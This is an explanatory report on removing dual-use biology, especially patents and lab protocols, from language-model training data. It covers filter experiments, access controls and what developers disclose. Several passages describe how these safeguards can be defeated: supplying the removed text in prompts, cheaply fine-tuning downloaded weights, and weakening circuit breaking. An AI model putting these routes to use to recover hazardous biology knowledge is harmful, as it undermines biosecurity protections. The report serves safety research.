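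The two studies' results may differ because the laboratory tasks required practical skill. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to keep a sample sterile. In the cloning task, the models also often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and reagents, which a novice would have had trouble noticing. Some participants may not have made good use of the models, since 40% of those with access never uploaded an image. But people who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture.

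The trial can't show what models gained from training on protocols. Both groups could read free protocols online, so the trial measured how much a model helped beyond those protocols. A model that had learned a lot from protocols might still have added little, because participants could find the same instructions with a web search.

The results may also be out of date. In an account published by the AI evaluation organization METR (2026), one of the trial's organizers calls it a snapshot of mid-2025. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. The organizer recommends starting a new trial about every six months and estimates that this one cost $1.9 million.

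## Filtering patents and protocols from training data

A developer that wants its model to know less dual-use biology can filter patents and protocols in several ways. The simplest is to leave out whole sources, but nearly all the text lost this way is harmless. Judging each document separately is much more selective. In the most detailed public test of this method, filtered models did much worse than unfiltered ones on dual-use biology questions and about as well on general knowledge. The researchers did not report how the filter performed on patents or protocols.

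The table lists the main options, from least to most precise.

| Option | What it removes from patents | What it removes from protocol repositories | Harmless biology lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out the source | Every patent, in all fields | Every protocol | All of it |
| Lower the repeats | A random share, if repeats are below 1 | Nothing, if repeats stay at 1 or above | The same share as for dual-use biology |
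| Keep it out of annealing | Nothing from the main phase | Nothing from the main phase | None from the main phase |
| Remove sections | The examples | The steps, which are most of the text | Most harmless methods |
| Judge each document | Patents flagged as dual-use | Protocols flagged as dual-use | Documents flagged by mistake |

### Leaving out or reducing a source

If Kandpal and colleagues had left patents out of Comma's training data, they would have removed 41.3 billion tokens. By the middle estimate, only about 2% of that text is procedural biology, and most of it is presumably routine. About 96% of the procedural biology in the training mixture would have remained.

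Leaving out a protocol repository removes far less text, but most of that text is laboratory instruction. A developer who dropped BioProCorpus because of its microbiology and virology protocols would also lose the other nine-tenths of the collection, including protocols for imaging, cell culture and plant science. Copies of some protocols would still enter the training data through PubMed Central and web crawls.

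Halving the repeats would remove some patents from the training data but no protocols. If the patents' repeats fell from 0.25 to 0.125, each patent would have a one-in-eight chance of being included, whatever its subject. If a repository's repeats fell from six to three, the model would still train on every protocol three times.

OpenAI tried something similar when it trained gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report that the company cut several unnamed biology datasets roughly in half. They compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which had similar general abilities but was trained without this reduction. After they trained both models not to refuse questions, the two had similar biology scores, so the reduction seems to have had little effect. This was not a controlled experiment,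 because the models may have differed in other ways.

Keeping a source out of annealing, as Comma's developers did with patents, is milder than removing it from training entirely. It could matter more for protocols, since BioProCorpus might supply about a quarter of the procedural biology in an annealing mix like Comma's. The model would still learn ordinary techniques from the protocols during the main training phase. No experiment described here tested this option alone.

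### Removing sections

The Pile, which kept only the background sections of patents, shows that a developer can select parts of documents on a large scale. To remove laboratory methods, a developer could delete the examples from each patent and keep the rest. The plasmid patent would lose its tested recipe for the new buffer but keep its explanation of why the buffer is useful. This approach would delete harmless examples as well as dual-use ones.

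Removing the examples from patents would also be hard to automate. Freilich's algorithm could process a separate examples section in only about half of the chemistry and biology patents she studied. In the others, a developer would have to find the examples within the description or delete the whole description.

Protocols are poorly suited to having their methods removed. Without its steps, a protocol for transforming bacteria would have little left except a title, a summary and a list of materials. Research papers could lose their methods sections and still report their findings, but removing those sections would remove most of the harmless techniques in a corpus like Comma's.

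### The Deep Ignorance experiment

O'Brien and colleagues released *Deep Ignorance* in 2025 and published it at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2026. Their filter had two stages. The first checked documents against a blocklist of 6,178 scientific terms, which a language model had extracted from 15,231 papers that experts had labeled as related to biological threats. The team kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences in the labeled biology papers were in these threat-related papers. Documents with fewer than two of the terms, over 90% of the total, passed without further checks.

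In the second stage, a small classifier scored the remaining documents. The team trained it on about 198,000 labeled examples, and its examples of dual-use biology came almost entirely from scientific papers. To add variety, the team had a language model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles. They also added about 75,000 web documents that another model had labeled.

The team compared two main versions of the filter. The Strong Filter used only the blocklist and removed every document it flagged, 8.42% of pretraining documents (about 34.5 million) and 9.36% of annealing documents. The Weak Filter handled pretraining data the same way, but in annealing it also used the classifier and removed 4.96% of documents. Even with the blocklist and the classifier used in both phases, filtering added only 0.83% to the computation needed for training.

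They trained each 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch on 550 billion tokens, the first 500 billion from a web corpus and the last 50 billion for annealing. They measured dual-use biology knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of four-choice questions about material that is fairly harmless in itself but related to biological threats.

Models can often guess the correct answers to such questions from the choices alone. Three other models did so for 405 of the questions, so the team dropped those and kept 868. They also made a harder version of the test, in which the model never sees the choices together. Random guessing would score 25% on either version.

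| Main phase | Annealing | Dual-use biology, choices shown | Dual-use biology, choices hidden | MMLU (general knowledge) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | No filter | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.0% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist (Strong Filter) | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist | Both stages (Weak Filter) | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Both stages | Both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |
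| Both stages | Blocklist | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% | 56.2% |

Every filtered model scored close to chance when the answer choices were hidden, but kept between half and two-thirds of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing when they were shown. The Strong Filter removed almost twice as many annealing documents as the Weak Filter, but the model trained with it averaged only about half a point lower on the two dual-use tests.

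Filtering barely changed general performance. The Weak Filter model's average was higher than the unfiltered model's almost entirely because of one test, which involves predicting the last word of a passage. Its scores on the other three tests were within half a point of the unfiltered model's. O'Brien and colleagues also tested high school and college biology, and describe the overall effects on general performance as minor.

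None of these tests measured whether a model could write or correct a laboratory protocol. The results therefore show how filtering affected factual knowledge, but its effect on procedural skill could be larger or smaller.

The paper doesn't report separate results for patents or protocols. For each filter, it breaks down the removed annealing documents by source: web pages, research papers, Wikipedia, a question-and-answer site, and collections of practice questions and instructions. Any patents or protocols in the web pages are included in the totals. The scores for the whole corpus don't measure how accurately the filter handled either kind of document.

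### Harmless documents that filters remove

The blocklist flagged a lot of harmless text. On a test set that included web pages, it caught 98% of the target documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were targets. Even with the classifier, the Weak Filter removed a report on oil prices during the pandemic, an encyclopedia entry about a canceled basketball tournament, and a question about hiding a program's source code.

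A blocklist used alone could be especially likely to remove harmless laboratory protocols. The published sample of terms includes ordinary enzymes and laboratory supplies, which protocols list by name. The blocklist would remove a harmless cloning protocol that contained two of these terms.

Patents pose a different problem because they are long. The blocklist flags a patent if two of its terms appear anywhere in the text, and the classifier rejects a whole document if any part of it scores too high. A patent on a harmless buffer could therefore be filtered out because of one paragraph about possible uses.

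A developer can replace some of the biology text that filtering removes. For the Weak Filter's annealing data, O'Brien and colleagues replaced the removed documents with ones that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had approved. This kept the amount of scientific text about the same, which may be one reason the model's general scores held up.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found a similar tradeoff in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They used a classifier to remove documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on questions related to those weapons fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, which erased a third of the model's lead over random guessing. The filter caused no significant loss on other tests at that setting, but more aggressive filtering reduced performance, mainly in ordinary chemistry and biology.

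### Filtering within a document

A more precise filter can remove a passage and leave the rest of the document. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained classifiers to label individual tokens. They then either replaced the unwanted tokens with a placeholder or left them in the text without training the model to predict them. They used medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and tried to remove it while preserving related biology.

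For the same reduction in medical knowledge, filtering tokens reduced knowledge of biology less than filtering whole documents did. After token filtering, the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. After document filtering, the equivalent was about one-thirtieth of the computation. The token-filtered model also scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

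This method could suit patents, because a developer could remove one harmful example and keep a dozen harmless ones. It would help less with protocols, where most of the text is often about a single laboratory method. Rathi and Radford trained their models on educational web pages and did not report results for patents or protocols.

### What developers disclose

According to its 2025 model card for gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", with filters it had already used for GPT-4o. The data section of the GPT-5 system card describes filtering in more general terms, as the removal of personal information and harmful or sensitive content.

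Anthropic has published more about its methods. Chen and colleagues compared six kinds of classifier and reported the effects on several tests, but they did not give the size of their models or the share of documents they removed.

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, from April 2026, rates the model "high risk" for chemistry and biology before safeguards. Its summary of safeguards lists refusals, detection of persistent misuse and long-term monitoring, but not filtering of the pretraining data.

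Developers of specialized biological models, which learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, have sometimes been more specific about what they exclude. The training data for Evo 2 excludes the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and the data for the open version of ESM3 excludes a large set of viral proteins. These exclusions are easier to describe because sequence databases label each entry by organism, whereas a patent or protocol can mention many organisms for different reasons.

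O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had mentioned filtering, but none had explained precisely what they removed, how much, or how well it worked. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman, a co-author of the paper, blames this lack of detail on competition and concern about copyright. None of the disclosures described here mentions patents or protocol repositories, so outsiders can't tell whether developers treat them differently from other text.

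### Grading biological data and controlling access

A developer could sort dual-use biology by risk and restrict only the riskiest part instead of deleting all of it. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this idea on protein sequences in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They defined six nested tiers of proteins, from all viral proteins and their close relatives down to the proteins of a single virus, and then trained models without the broader tiers.

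Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and had almost no effect on their predictions for other proteins. Most of the damage was to predictions about viruses that infect people, though mainly for one family of viruses that the unfiltered models predicted especially well. A similar filter for protocols would be harder to apply, because someone would have to judge what each method makes possible, and a routine step may matter only in combination with others.

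Another proposal, from O'Brien and colleagues, is to keep dual-use documents out of training and put them in a restricted database that a provider could let models search for vetted users. Protocols would suit this arrangement because the retrieval experiments by Liu and colleagues showed that models use retrieved protocols well. A university laboratory could have access to the full collection, while the public model searched only a screened copy.

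A developer can also control access to knowledge inside the model. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes research with AE Studio on GRAM, a method that adds a separate group of artificial neurons for each category of dual-use knowledge. When the model trains on text in that category, only the matching group learns from it. The developer can later delete the group or leave it in place for trusted users. With four categories, one training run produced a model with 16 possible configurations.

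GRAM worked about as well as data filtering in models with up to 5 billion parameters. The researchers measured how well the models predicted text rather than how well they did practical tasks, and they have not used GRAM in Anthropic's production models. A developer using GRAM would still need to decide which patents and protocols belong in each category.

Both kinds of access control depend on the developer keeping control of the full model. If the developer released the weights with the dual-use neurons still in place, anyone could use those neurons.

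### Public text and text in prompts

Critics object that patents and free protocols remain public after filtering, so a person who can't get a method from a model may find it with a search. Filtering is meant to reduce the additional help a model can give, such as explaining an omitted step or combining several sources. In the mid-2025 laboratory trial, models gave novices no clear advantage over the internet alone, which suggests this additional help was limited. Newer models might offer more, which would make filtering more useful.

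A user can also supply the text that filtering removed. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of papers related to biological threats. Their filtered models scored near chance without the relevant abstract, but almost as well as the unfiltered model when it was in the prompt. Someone who already had a patent could paste it in, and a model with web access might find it without being asked.

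However, each answer was in the abstract, and the team chose questions that a nonexpert could easily answer after reading it. Patents and papers often omit steps, and a filtered model might be worse at filling those gaps, which the experiment did not test.

Developers can combine filtering with other safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues tried circuit breaking, extra training that disrupts a model's internal processing of unwanted topics. This made the filtered models much worse at using the abstracts. But no model withstood being both given the text and further trained on related papers. A company that runs its own model can also monitor prompts and searches, which it can't do for a model that people have downloaded.

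### Retraining a filtered model

Anyone who downloads a model can try to teach it the material that was filtered out. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on up to 305 million tokens from papers related to biological threats. The models' scores rose but stayed below the unfiltered model's. Safeguards added after pretraining failed much sooner. One of them, circuit breaking, weakened even when the researchers trained the model on unrelated encyclopedia articles.

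The computing needed to overcome this resistance is cheap. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would cost less than $100 if suitable data were available. In their own experiments, retraining the largest protein model to recover its ability to predict viral proteins cost about $80.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that the data may be the real obstacle, because creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000. Choosing the right text does seem to matter, since a filtered model learned more from papers that experts had selected than from the same amount of text from documents that the team's own filter had removed. Patents and protocols are often free, so how well this reply applies to them depends on how much expert work it takes to select useful ones.

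Developers may be able to increase the amount of text needed to retrain a model on knowledge that was filtered out. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) alternated normal training on filtered text with steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text, which they used as a substitute for dangerous knowledge. A model with 1 billion parameters trained this way needed more than 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone.

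The experiments all used models much smaller and weaker than today's best. On the full set of WMDP-Bio questions, O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model scored 52.8%, while Meta reports 88.4% for Muse Spark. Rathi and Radford found that filtering had a larger effect as models grew, as did Maiwald and colleagues, but their largest models had only 1.8 billion and 3 billion parameters, respectively.

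### The cost to useful biology

Effective filtering may remove biology that scientists need, and this is the hardest objection to answer. A broad filter could make the model less useful for developing vaccines or diagnosing infections. A narrow filter preserves more of that biology but may leave enough related knowledge for a capable model to work out what was removed. Anthropic acknowledges that some dual-use abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

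The experiments so far suggest that careful filtering does little harm to a model's general knowledge, but they don't measure how much less useful it makes the model for laboratory work. Researchers could start by giving harmless protocol tasks to the filtered and unfiltered models that O'Brien and colleagues released. These models are small, though, and might do too badly on such tasks for any difference to appear.

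Another objection is that filtering could enable censorship. *Position* (2026) argues that the methods developers use to remove harmful content can also suppress facts or viewpoints. A filter's criteria might also expand over time from dangerous methods to politically inconvenient research. Publishing the criteria and the removed documents would let outsiders check for this, but could also direct people to the material the developer wanted to restrict. O'Brien and colleagues published their models and described their filters, but withheld the removed documents as a precaution.
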